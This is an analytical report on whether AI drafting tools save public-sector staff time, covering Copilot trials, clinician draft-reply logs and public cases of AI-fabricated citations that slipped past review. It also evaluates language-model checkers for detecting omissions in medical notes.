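Errors in the third row can pass every check that relies on documents. OPM's *Competency based classification process guidance* tells classifiers to grade a position on its actual duties and to count higher-level duties only if they are "regular and significant, not incidental". Suppose the AI writes that an analyst negotiates contracts, because analysts in similar posts do, but this analyst only sits in on the meetings. The sentence is well written and consistent with the standard, so the classifier has no reason to doubt it.

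The manager is the only reviewer in the tool's process who is sure to know what the job involves, but may not object to a draft that overstates it. Many managers would welcome a higher grade, since better pay makes a post easier to fill. A classifier can examine the work itself in a desk audit, but this usually involves interviewing the employee, and a new post has no employee to interview. OPM's *Classification Services* offers agencies desk audits and interviews to validate the work, but these are separate from USA Class.

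As in the job-post experiment, the main concern is vague or borrowed text. A manager who gives short answers in the first stage will get duties that the AI has filled in from other jobs, and most of them will sound right. But the federal tool asks several questions instead of one, and a trained classifier reads the result. Federal managers are also much less likely than the freelancers' employers to create posts they don't intend to fill, because an agency normally needs funding and approval before it can hire.

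Many agencies use one standard description for a group of similar posts, so they sometimes want a draft that borrows its text from the others. The borrowed text is an error when the post differs from the rest of the group.

### How much drafting time the tool saves

It is unclear how much drafting time USA Class saves. OPM's press release says the tool will "significantly shorten timelines" but gives no figure for the time saved, and neither does Kupor's post. Excella writes that specialists who once spent hours on the standards can now produce a structured description in "a fraction of the time", but gives no number. FedManager's *OPM Debuts AI Tool to Cut Hiring Paperwork*, which draws on Federal News Network's coverage of the launch, also has no figure for time saved and quotes an industry expert who had not yet seen "how well it works".

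To be useful, a figure would have to cover the classifier's work as well as the manager's. A manager's first draft might take half as long while the classifier spends more time correcting it, as happened with several of the tools in the timed trials.

No error rate for USA Class appears to have been published. Excella mentions "rigorous evaluation at every stage of development", so OPM or its contractor may have one. Without a published rate, an agency can't work out how long its staff should spend checking drafts, or whether the tool saves time after counting the time spent on later corrections.

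By a rough calculation, the error rate could matter more than the time saved. A GS-12 earns about 20% more in base pay than a GS-11, and over a year that difference would pay for roughly 400 hours of a GS-11's work. Suppose the tool saves an hour per description, half the two hours in the earlier invented example. If it also leads to one more GS-11 job being wrongly graded GS-12, the extra pay cancels the savings from about 400 descriptions each year until someone corrects the grade.

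At that cost, and with the ten-minute average search time from the same example, checking for this kind of error is worthwhile if at least about 0.04% of drafts contain one. An agency would need more than 7,000 consecutive clean drafts to show that its rate is lower than that. These figures hold only if reviewers can find the error, and they exclude grades that are too low. Such grades save the agency money at the employee's expense, so an agency that considered only its own budget would have little reason to look for them.

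### Grading errors in descriptions written by hand

To judge the tool fairly, an agency also needs to know how often people assign the wrong grade without it. Excella describes manual grading as "vulnerable to human error" and warns that wrong grades raise staff costs and legal risks. OPM also presents accurate classification as a way to avoid costly errors. Neither gives an error rate for manual grading, so the argument that USA Class makes grading more accurate lacks a figure for manual grading as well as for the tool.

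If agencies gave the wrong grade to some of the jobs in the tool's collection of 300,000 documents, a draft based on those documents could repeat the mistake. A reviewer who compared the draft with similar descriptions would find that they agreed, and could miss the error.

Measuring the rate would take some care because grading involves judgement. OPM's *The Classifier's Handbook* (1991) calls itself "a guide to good judgment, not a substitute for it". Two qualified classifiers could grade the same duties differently, so an audit would need at least two working separately and a record of how often they disagree. The classifiers would also have to interview the manager or the employee, since the written duties may be wrong.

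If 10% of descriptions written without AI had the wrong grade and 5% of those drafted with it did, an audit would need about 430 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would be manageable for the federal government, which hires for about 150,000 jobs a year by Kupor's count. Agencies could choose at random which positions to draft with the tool, so that it wasn't used only for the easy ones. OPM already lets agencies run limited pilots by restricting who is invited to use it.

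## Usage logs and staff reports from tools in use

OPM has published no figures on time saved by USA Class, but other governments have asked staff how much time they save with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software such as Word and Outlook. Staff usually report saving about 20 minutes to an hour a day. Some hospitals have more objective evidence for a different tool, which drafts replies to patients' messages. Their record systems log when a clinician opens a message, starts a reply and sends it, and these logs show little or no time saved.

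### Twenty-six minutes a day

The largest set of staff reports comes from the UK Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). From October to December 2024, 12 public organisations gave Copilot to 20,000 staff. In a survey near the end, 7,115 of them estimated their average daily time saving by choosing a band, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to more than an hour. The Government Digital Service used the middle of each band, counted the top band as 60 minutes, and calculated an average saving of 26 minutes a day. About 17% of users noticed no clear time saving.

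The Government Digital Service doesn't list checking time among the survey topics. Some respondents may have subtracted the time they spent checking Copilot's work from the savings they reported, but there is no way to tell from their answers who did.

Respondents also used Copilot more than their colleagues did. Only 2% of respondents had never used it, while about 20% of licence holders hadn't used it in the previous 30 days. If that 20% saved no time and the rest saved as much as the respondents, the average saving falls to about 21 minutes. If everyone who didn't answer the survey saved no time, it falls to about 9 minutes.

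Nobody counted errors in the finished work. Even if the estimated saving of 26 minutes a day is right, one extra missed error per person every two weeks would cancel it if the error took more than about four hours to fix.

### A diary entry for every task

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, studied its own 1,000 licence holders more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). Staff kept a diary for a week, listing each task they had used Copilot for, the hours it took, and the hours they thought it would have taken without Copilot. The department analysed 300 diaries, a response rate of 32%, covering 1,424 tasks.

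The department then made a correction that the larger survey lacks. It counted all the time spent on a task as a loss if the person hadn't used Copilot's output or had done the task only because Copilot was available.

| Task | Hours saved, as reported | After counting unused output as a loss | After also counting extra tasks as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Drafting written documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
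| Generating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Drafting documents had the best average result, which is encouraging for the work considered here, but a few large entries pull the averages up. In the department's charts of the raw data, the answers for every kind of task centre on a saving of about zero, and most of the extreme values are savings. Some people had also typed minutes into a box meant for hours. The department removed the entries it judged wrong, though it can't have recognised every mistake.

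Multiplying each task's corrected average by the number of times staff recorded it gives about 610 hours saved across the 300 diaries, or roughly 24 minutes per person per working day. The larger survey found a similar saving of 26 minutes. This agreement is only limited evidence that the figures are accurate, because both depend on people's guesses about how long the work would have taken without Copilot.

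Microsoft's usage data for the department allows a rough check on the figure of 26 minutes saved a day. Licence holders took an average of 72 Copilot actions each over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day, so the average action would have to save 23 minutes. A first draft of a briefing might save that much, but a polished email probably wouldn't.

### What happened when someone watched

The Department for Business and Trade worried about self-reporting too, so its researchers timed 11 people on set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst who didn't know who had used Copilot scored the results.

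| Task | Time with Copilot (min:sec) | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Making a PowerPoint slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 |

Each average covers only two or three people, so one slow worker could account for much of the 29-minute gap in summarising, but the comparison with the diaries is still useful. Diarists put the saving on an email at 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, but the people observed took less than eight minutes to write one without Copilot, and using it saved 13 seconds. Diarists also reported saving about 36 minutes on data analysis, but the observed Copilot users were slower and less accurate at it.

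The department concludes that reporting bias had only a small effect on the time savings it reported. I doubt this because the results of two of the four tasks contradict the diaries. On the slide task, the Copilot users finished almost eight minutes sooner, but their work was much less accurate.

Unlike the larger survey, the diary covered checking. Staff recorded whether quality assurance had taken more or less time than it would have without Copilot, though not how many minutes. They reported spending less time checking in 51% of email tasks, and more time in 30% of tasks involving presentations. A shorter check could mean that the draft had fewer slips or that the user trusted it too much, and the answers don't show which. The published results also combine people who did no check with people who thought the comparison made no sense, so they don't give the share of output that went unchecked.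 In interviews, some users said they might not review output thoroughly if they weren't going to share it.

About 22% of diarists had noticed Copilot presenting false or misleading information as fact, and 43% said they had not. The rest were unsure, hadn't used Copilot or gave no answer. The 43% figure is weak evidence that Copilot was accurate, because the physicians in Biro and Ratwani's experiment missed two thirds of the faulty replies.

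The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement in those who had it. But productivity wasn't a main aim of the evaluation and the department collected little data on it, so it could easily have missed a modest gain.

### A comparison with staff who had no Copilot

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compares 1,716 Copilot users with 2,535 staff without it. In early 2025, both groups reported how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. The department estimates that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day.

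That number depends heavily on the adjustment for interest in AI. Before any adjustment, users reported spending 10 minutes less than non-users. Adjusting for grade, age, job and health raised the estimate only to 11 or 12 minutes. It rose to 19 when the department adjusted for interest in AI.

The department's explanation is that people keen on AI tend to spend longer on these tasks anyway, which hides part of Copilot's effect. That may be true, but users reported their original interest only after months with the tool, and the department acknowledges that the experience may have affected their answers. If the people who saved the most time also remembered being the most interested, the adjustment could distort the estimate.

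The 19-minute figure is also ambiguous. The department describes it as a daily saving across eight tasks, but defines the measure as an average over them. The estimates for individual tasks range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching and average 19, so the figure looks like a saving per task. If so, someone who did all eight tasks every day would save more than two and a half hours. When the department asked users how much time Copilot saved them, only 30% said more than an hour.

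The department reports no survey question about checking time, but in its 19 interviews a few people said that verifying the output had sometimes used up the time saved. One of them said that Copilot had "definitely cut down my time" over a longer period, but also recalled a task that would have been better done by hand from the start.

### Australia and a survey in ten countries

Staff in the Australian government's Copilot trial gave the highest estimates. *Productivity*, a chapter of the official evaluation, reports savings of about an hour a day on first drafts and about the same on summaries. It calls these figures a likely upper bound, because they assume that staff do each task every day. They can't be added together, because the averages for all nine activities in the survey would total more than six hours, most of a working day.

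The evaluation doesn't report asking how many minutes people spent checking, but respondents could say that Copilot had added time to a task. About 3% said so for first drafts and 7% for slides. Many participants brought up checking on their own. Some had read whole documents looking for errors, and most output needed editing to suit its audience. In a separate survey by the industry department, 60% of participants said they had made a moderate to significant number of edits.

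The evaluation's summary page, *Evaluation findings*, reports that verification and editing offset some of the time savings. Some staff found that verifying and editing a summary or transcript took longer than producing one themselves, according to iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations*, but nobody measured how common this was.

*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public employees in ten countries. About 80% of those who had used generative AI said it made them more productive, and 45% were worried about accuracy. The researchers report no estimate in minutes and no question about time spent checking.

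They also found that only 29% of users thought AI had raised what their employer expected of them, which they suggest casts doubt on how much AI has changed the work so far. I'm less sure, because a manager who doesn't know about a tool has no reason to raise expectations. In the EU countries, 65% of respondents had used generative AI at work, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. The sample came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Almost two thirds were under 40, and a third worked in education, so the percentages don't describe public employees in general.

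| Source | What staff reported | Question about checking time |
|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 26 minutes saved a day | Not among the listed topics |
| Department for Business and Trade | 1.3 hours saved per document drafted, after corrections | Yes, but only whether it took more or less time |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 19 minutes saved a day, compared with non-users | None reported, but some interviewees raised it |
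| Australian trial (*Productivity*) | About an hour saved a day on first drafts | None reported, but many participants raised it |
| Esnaashari and colleagues | About 80% of users more productive | None reported |

### Seconds in the message logs

The best log study of AI-drafted text is *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024), conducted at a university health system in San Diego in 2023. The researchers recruited 52 physicians and randomly assigned 25 to get AI drafts immediately and 27 to get them three weeks later. Another 70 physicians in the same departments worked without drafts.

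The log recorded two durations for each of 10,679 replies. Reading time ran from when the physician selected the message to the click that started a reply, either from the draft or from a blank page. Reply time ran from that click until the physician sent the message. Together they cover the time spent reading, checking and correcting the draft, which respondents in the surveys of civil servants had to estimate for themselves.

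With drafts available, reading time rose by 21.8% and replies were 17.9% longer. Reply time fell by 5.9%, but this could be due to chance. Before the drafts arrived, physicians in the first group typically spent 26 seconds reading and 70 seconds replying, so these changes would mean about six more seconds of reading and about four fewer seconds of writing.

The study doesn't rule out a saving, because the confidence interval for reply time runs from 16.6% less to 6.2% more. A 16.6% reduction would save about 12 seconds. Some of the extra reading time may be unrelated to the drafts. In the group that got drafts later, typical reading time rose from 25 to 29 seconds before anyone in it had one, and to 32 seconds afterwards. Tai-Seale and colleagues allowed for such trends by comparing the groups, but the interval for reading time is still wide, from 5% to 41% more.

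In a New York study of a similar tool, clinicians replied about 7% faster when they used a draft, but they used drafts only 19.4% of the time. That works out to a saving of about 1.4% across all replies. Part of the 7% may come from easier messages, since clinicians presumably chose the drafts that needed the least work.

The system in New York also produced drafts for the 80% of messages that got no reply. If the 19.4% is a share of replies, fewer than 4 in every 100 drafts were used in a reply. If an ordinary reply takes 100 seconds, the drafts save an average of about 1.4 seconds per reply, and there are nearly five unused drafts for each reply. Looking at each unused draft for about 0.3 seconds would cancel that saving. Clinicians may learn to ignore drafts they don't need, but they have to look at a draft to know whether it is any good.

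Low use seems to be normal for these tools. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, including three at other health systems where clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of drafts. In one of the three, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. These figures all come from GPT-4, and people might well use more drafts from newer models. That would increase the time saved on replies but would not help with messages that need no answer.

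### The Dartmouth study measured editing

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a much larger study, presented in July 2026, of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors. The researchers compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies and used the amount of editing as their measure of workload. They didn't measure how long the editing took, which the article says future work will study, so the results don't establish the headline's claim about time.

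The comparison still shows what the drafts got wrong. They were often too long, included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, and failed to ask follow-up questions. In one case, a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might call for a change in diet, while the doctor asked whether she could be pregnant. A doctor can correct this kind of omission in a few words once they have thought of the question.

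*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) tests ways of adapting language models to draft replies for clinicians, such as telling the model which themes a good reply should cover. According to the university's article, adaptation cut editing by 26%. Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author, predicts in the article that this could save a busy clinician an hour or two a day. He also guesses that drafts help substantially only when doctors need to edit less than 30% of the text.

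The amount of editing may be a poor guide to time saved. The physicians in the study by Zhang and colleagues were well below Burdick's threshold, at about 8%, and still reported no significant saving.

### Case records from two Brazilian offices

Logs of official casework are rare, but *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) provides some from two government offices in Brasília. Staff took a 20-hour course and used free AI tools to draft decisions and technical reports, and a person had to review every draft. The government's case system recorded how long each case stayed in the office.

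In a health department office that handles disciplinary cases, the average time fell 18%, from 17.9 days in 2023 to 14.7 in 2024. In an office that checks contracts and spending, it halved from 34 days in 2024 to 17 in 2025.

The health office also handled 10% fewer cases in the second year, which could have shortened the queue without AI. A smaller caseload doesn't explain the results at the other office, which handled 31% more cases and wrote 85% more technical reports. But neither office had a comparison group, and Gomes designed the method, taught the course and managed both units.

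Elapsed days also differ from working time. A case can wait two weeks for an hour's work, so changing how staff handle the queue could halve the average number of elapsed days without reducing the staff time spent on each document. Elapsed time may matter more to the applicant or department waiting for an answer. The health office's report says that nobody reported AI-related problems, but this does not show how many errors there were.

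### Why the reports and the logs disagree

Part of the gap is real, because the logs and the staff reports cover different work. A message to a patient takes a minute or two, so there is little time to save, whereas a briefing can take hours. The message logs therefore can't disprove the 1.3-hour saving that diarists in the Department for Business and Trade reported for drafting a document. To test that figure, someone would have to log the time civil servants spend on briefings with and without AI, as officials did for interview summaries in the Home Office's asylum pilots.

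Memory is another part of the explanation. To report a saving, people have to compare the time a task took with a guess at how long it would have taken without AI. Judging by the observed emails, such guesses can be far off. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found a larger error in 2025 when it timed experienced programmers. They believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it, a misjudgement of about 40 percentage points. That study covered coding with early-2025 tools, so the 40-point figure doesn't carry over to a civil servant's estimate of time saved on a letter. But it shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether they gained or lost time.

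People may also mistake easier work for faster work. Hu and colleagues describe a pilot at Stanford in which clinicians' scores for task load and work exhaustion fell significantly, but the logs showed no change in the time they spent reading or writing messages. In another study in the review, 72% of clinicians thought AI drafts could reduce their mental effort, but only 41% thought the drafts could reduce the time they spent on messages. Editing a draft is less tiring than writing from scratch, so people could easily remember the job as shorter. Reducing fatigue is useful even if it saves no time, and it might help people check more carefully, though none of these studies tested that.

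Staff can easily leave out unused drafts when they report time savings. The Department for Work and Pensions asked users how much time Copilot saved them "on the tasks for which it is used", so someone who read a draft, rejected it and wrote the text by hand might reasonably have left that time out. A log records it anyway, at least for messages that get a reply. When the Department for Business and Trade counted unused output as a loss, the reported saving fell from 48 minutes to 18 for presentations, but only from 90 minutes to 84 for written documents. Omitting unused drafts therefore matters less for the drafting that civil servants chose to do with Copilot than for a tool that drafts a reply to every message.

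Finally, most of the people in these averages had asked for the tool. The Department for Work and Pensions gave licences to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues. It warns that wanting to keep Copilot may have influenced their answers, and 77% were extremely interested in an extension. The Department for Business and Trade gave about 30% of its licences to randomly chosen staff, but only 18% of the diaries came from them, so volunteers were about twice as likely to return one. The randomly chosen staff who returned a diary were as satisfied as the volunteers. The San Diego physicians with drafts had also volunteered, but their times came from a log, so their enthusiasm couldn't change the figures.

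## Documented cases in which errors passed review

Staff surveys and usage logs don't capture errors that nobody noticed at the time. Some of these errors are discovered after release, and the inquiry that follows may establish who read the draft and what they checked. In several of the cases below, a reviewer read the draft and missed the errors, while in others the draft never went through the review that should have caught them.

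### A child protection report that contradicted itself

In 2023 a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT while writing a report for the Children's Court, which had to decide whether a young child needed protection. According to the state information commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (OVIC, 2024), the court report recorded that the child's father had used a doll for sexual purposes. It later listed the same doll among the "age-appropriate toys" that showed how well the parents supported the child's development. The worker's team manager reviewed the report and signed it off.

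The manager could have noticed the contradiction without the case file, because both passages were in the report. The report also contained American spellings and sentences that made no sense. The worker claimed to have checked ChatGPT's output too, but OVIC doubted that the check was careful. OVIC faulted the department for having no rules or training on AI tools, but that doesn't explain how the manager missed the contradiction.

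### Deloitte's review caught some errors and missed others

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to examine the rules and software the department uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025. In a letter that Australia's Department of Finance later released, the firm said its staff had used AI in the final steps before publication to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. The staff gave the AI tools the full list of sources, but the published report still cited books and articles that don't exist.

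Deloitte wrote in a letter that its staff had reviewed the AI output and "corrected some errors" but not all of them. It didn't say how many they corrected, so the detection rate can't be calculated from the letter.

The client also checked the references. Three days before delivery, an official sent Deloitte a list of broken links in the footnotes, according to emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The official called them "formatting issues", and most did come from a stray space in the web address. But the invented books and articles had no links, so clicking every link in the report would not have exposed them.

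On 22 August a journalist asked the department about four works that seemed not to exist or had the wrong title. That evening Deloitte assured the department that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the journalist asked about a quotation in the main text, which Deloitte had attributed to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a judge's order. The order has no such paragraphs. So Deloitte had missed an invented quotation even after learning that the report contained false references.

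The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had agreed to AI use only for analysing computer code and hadn't known that Deloitte had also used it on the citations. In a letter the department released, a deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, wrote that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. An official who knew that AI had worked on the citations might have looked some of them up instead of only testing the links.

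### Drafts that skipped the usual checks

Two US federal judges withdrew rulings in July 2025 after lawyers pointed out errors. Judge Julien Neals's ruling in New Jersey contained quotations that don't exist, and Judge Henry Wingate's order in Mississippi referred to parties and allegations unconnected to the case, according to Bloomberg Law (2025).

Both judges explained themselves in letters prompted by a senator's questions. Neals (2025) wrote that a law student intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or telling anyone. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help write the draft. In both offices, drafts normally go through several levels of review, including software that checks citations. The judges say that in each case staff mistakenly put an early draft on the public record before that review.

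If that is right, nobody had reviewed the two rulings, so they are not evidence that reviewers miss AI errors. They show that even a careful review can't catch errors if staff can release a document without it. Wingate now has a second clerk check every draft, and staff attach a printed copy of each case cited. Attaching copies should expose invented cases, since there would be nothing to print, but it wouldn't stop someone from posting the wrong file again.

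West Midlands Police in England also bypassed its own checks. In October 2025 the force wrote a report for a safety advisory group, a council panel for sports grounds. The panel was reconsidering its decision to ban fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham. Its chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The report cited a 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

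In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, traced the invented match to a Microsoft Copilot search. Cooke found that some of the report's material hadn't gone through the force's intelligence unit and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing it. As a result, the force hadn't properly validated everything it relied on.

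The force's leaders didn't know about the Copilot search either. On 6 January 2026 the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the force did not use AI. He wrote to correct this six days later. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) describes evidence that the search was unauthorised and that officers hadn't initially disclosed it to Guildford. The committee concluded that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence". It also criticised the panel for not challenging the police's account of earlier violence at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam, because those events were on the public record.

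The panel first decided on the ban eight days before it received this report, so the invented match can't have caused that decision. Better checks on AI output alone would not have made the report accurate, because AI was responsible for only some of its inaccuracies. Cooke listed eight and traced one to Copilot, though the Home Affairs Committee later found that Copilot was also the source of some claims about Amsterdam. The report said that 5,000 Dutch officers had policed the Amsterdam match. Guildford called this number a "professional assumption", and Dutch commanders told inspectors they had deployed 1,200.

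### Reference lists that nobody checked

South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy, which the government published for comment on 10 April 2026. The responsible minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it 16 days later because its reference list contained fictitious sources, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) quotes an explanation calling AI-generated citations the "most plausible" cause. This is weaker than the confirmation in the Australian, British and American cases.

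Malatsi has since admitted that "we didn't interrogate the bibliography" (Whitehead, 2026). Checking it would not have taken long. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that at least 10% of the academic references were fictitious, and the news site ITWeb counts up to six fictitious references. Together these figures imply that there were at most about 60 academic references. If six of 60 were fictitious, a reviewer who looked up 20 at random would have had a 92% chance of finding at least one of the six.

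The same spot check would have worked less well on an education plan that the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released in August 2025. At least 15 of its 450 sources were false, according to Plagiarism Today's *Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources* (2025). One was a film that a university had made up as a sample citation for its style guide. A reviewer who looked up 20 sources would have had only an even chance of finding a false one, and would have had to look up about 80 for a 95% chance. Both calculations assume that the reviewer recognises a false reference after looking it up. That is easy if the source doesn't exist, but if the source is real and doesn't support the claim, the reviewer has to read it.

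The local broadcaster VOCM (2025) reported that Bernard Davis, the education minister at the time, denied that AI had played a part, telling reporters "Absolutely not". After a change of government, the department said the references "generated by AI" were unacceptable, according to The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government*.

The plan's two lead authors said that committees and advisory groups had also contributed much of the text. One plausible explanation for the errors is that each contributor assumed someone else had checked the references, but no inquiry has established this.

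Deadline pressure is an equally plausible explanation, but it is also unproven. When the Australian official sent Deloitte the list of broken links, the department had until the end of the next day to comment, and Deloitte then had one day to make changes before delivery. That left little time to look up about 140 footnotes. But in its letters, Deloitte attributed the errors to AI tools and an incomplete review, not to the timetable.

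### Who found the errors and what they cost

| Document | Who found the errors | Time after release | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child protection report, Victoria | A lawyer in the same department | About a week | Report replaced, AI tools banned for child protection staff |
| Deloitte's report, Australia | A welfare law academic, who alerted journalists | Seven weeks | A$97,587 repaid, report corrected |
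| Federal ruling, New Jersey | Defence lawyers | 22 days | Ruling withdrawn and replaced |
| Federal order, Mississippi | The defendants | Three days or less | Order withdrawn and replaced |
| Police report, West Midlands | Journalists and MPs questioned it | About a month | Chief constable's departure, conduct investigation |
| Draft AI policy, South Africa | People outside the ministry | 16 days or less | Two officials suspended, policy delayed by about a year |
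| Education plan, Newfoundland and Labrador | The public broadcaster CBC reported them | Less than six weeks | Corrected version promised |

Victoria's was the only case in which someone inside the responsible body found the error first. Several of the outsiders who found errors in the other cases had expert knowledge or a strong reason to look. Chris Rudge, the academic who alerted journalists to Deloitte's report, specialises in health and welfare law, according to Fortune (2025). A specialist may know that a colleague never wrote a book cited in a footnote, but the title would look normal to most reviewers. The lawyers in the two US cases had clients who could lose because of a false quotation.

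Errors can take much longer to find. Deloitte also wrote a 526-page health staffing plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, which the province released in May 2025. Six months later, a local news outlet reported false citations in it, according to Fortune (2025).

The amount known to have been repaid is modest, but it is large compared with the value of the time AI can save on citations. Deloitte repaid A$97,587, less than a quarter of a A$440,000 contract, according to figures given to the Australian Senate and reported in the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). At an assumed rate of A$300 an hour, that would pay for about 325 hours of work. If AI saved ten hours on each report's citations, the repayment would cancel the savings from more than 30 reports. This estimate excludes the time both sides spent correcting the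 report, including the department's one-by-one check of the references.

Other consequences are harder to measure in time or money. Guildford left his post as chief constable of West Midlands Police under mounting pressure over the ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans, according to Hello Rayo's *West Midlands Police respond to Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban report*, but the invented match was only one of several criticisms of the force. South Africa now expects a new draft policy in March 2027. Newfoundland and Labrador's education plan cost more than C$755,000, according to The Independent's *PCs ‘not prioritizing’ review of AI policies following Education Accord scandal*. That figure covers the whole plan, and most of it would have been spent even without the false sources.

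### When a reviewer did catch the error

A lawyer in Victoria read a child protection report on the day of a further court hearing. Its unusual language and weak assessment of the risks to the child made the lawyer suspect that its author had used ChatGPT. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one, and the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC) found that the errors hadn't changed any decision about the child.

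The lawyer noticed errors that the manager, who worked for the same department, had missed in the same report, so the errors were possible to catch. The lawyer may have read the report more critically because it was for a hearing. One case can't show that lawyers are better reviewers than managers, and the lawyer's check came only after the court had had the report for about a week.

Errors caught before release seldom make the news, so the clearest examples come from two pilots described earlier. Home Office specialists removed faulty asylum summaries, and Hertfordshire police officers corrected witness statements. The police officers had spoken to the witnesses, whereas the managers and panel members in the public cases often had only the document.

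### Errors that never become public

Public cases can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents the same offices released without serious errors, or with errors that no one has found. About 3% of the references in the Newfoundland education plan were false, but that figure can't be used as a typical rate either, because the plan received this scrutiny for having false references.

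The cases also overrepresent errors that outsiders can check. Anyone can search for a book, a court order or a football result, but few outsiders could spot a wrong duty in a position description, and the people who could may never complain. Most of the known cases involve false statements, although omissions made up more than half of the errors found in the human audits of medical notes. An applicant whose letter lacks a paragraph about appeal rights may not know that anything is missing.

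Even a known error may never be counted as an AI error. In August 2026 a US federal judge wrote that the health department's funding notices for teenage pregnancy programmes cited studies that appeared not to exist or not to support its claims. A lawyer for the groups suing the department had found faults in five of seven footnotes, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). The judge called such citations "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but nobody has established that the department used AI.

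Victoria's child protection department looked for other cases only because its lawyer found the language of one report odd. It reviewed a year of cases handled by the worker's wider unit and found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100 of them. It had to rely on such signs because it couldn't see what staff had typed into the tool. A document can show these signs and still be accurate, so the 100 cases are not a count of errors.

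## Tests of ways to help the reviewer

An office that wants to catch more errors can have software check drafts, or it can change how staff review them. Researchers have tested the first approach more thoroughly. The software is usually a second language model, which reads the draft alongside its source and reports any problems.

### AI checkers and missing facts

Fox and colleagues tested such checkers on medical notes. They corrected notes against the transcripts, then made flawed copies with one change each, removing a fact from 293 and adding or altering something in 202. They measured how often a checker scored the flawed copy below the corrected note, where guessing would give 0.5.

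Eight versions of the checker scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but 0.50 to 0.63 on missing facts. Missing facts are harder to detect because the draft contains no statement for the model to compare with the transcript.

An office has no corrected copy to compare a document against, so its checker must judge the document without one. The version of the checker that flagged the most notes with omissions flagged 42% of them, but also 32% of the complete notes. Rewording the instructions or asking the model eight times changed how many notes it flagged but didn't make it usefully better at distinguishing notes with omissions from complete ones.

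Fox and colleagues got better results by replacing the question of whether anything is missing with many smaller questions:

1. **List the facts.** A model reads only the transcript and lists the facts that matter, about 39 per consultation. It doesn't see the note, so the note can't influence the list.
2. **Audit the list.** A model removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades how serious it would be to lose each of the others.
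3. **Check each fact.** A model decides whether each fact is in the note, and looks again for any that seem to be absent.
4. **Apply a rule.** Software flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

The rule in the last step matters because one missing fact in 38 barely changes an average. Complete notes contained 95.3% of their listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. On a smaller set of notes, a cut-off based on this average caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions, while the rule caught 20.6% with the same rate of false alarms.

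| Checker | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | Price per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general question, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% | $0.035 |
| Facts listed and checked in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Facts listed and checked in one request | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

The one-request version is cheaper and catches more, but it returns only a score, which leaves the reviewer to reread the whole note to find the error. The version with separate steps identifies the missing fact and quotes the transcript, so the reviewer knows where to look.

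Neither version finds enough omissions to replace a reader. Suppose 15% of an office's documents lack an important fact, about the same share as in the census of medical notes. Out of 1,000 documents, the version with separate steps would flag about 60, 37 of them correctly. Of the 940 it passed, 12% would still lack an important fact, so a reviewer would be wrong to read those less carefully.

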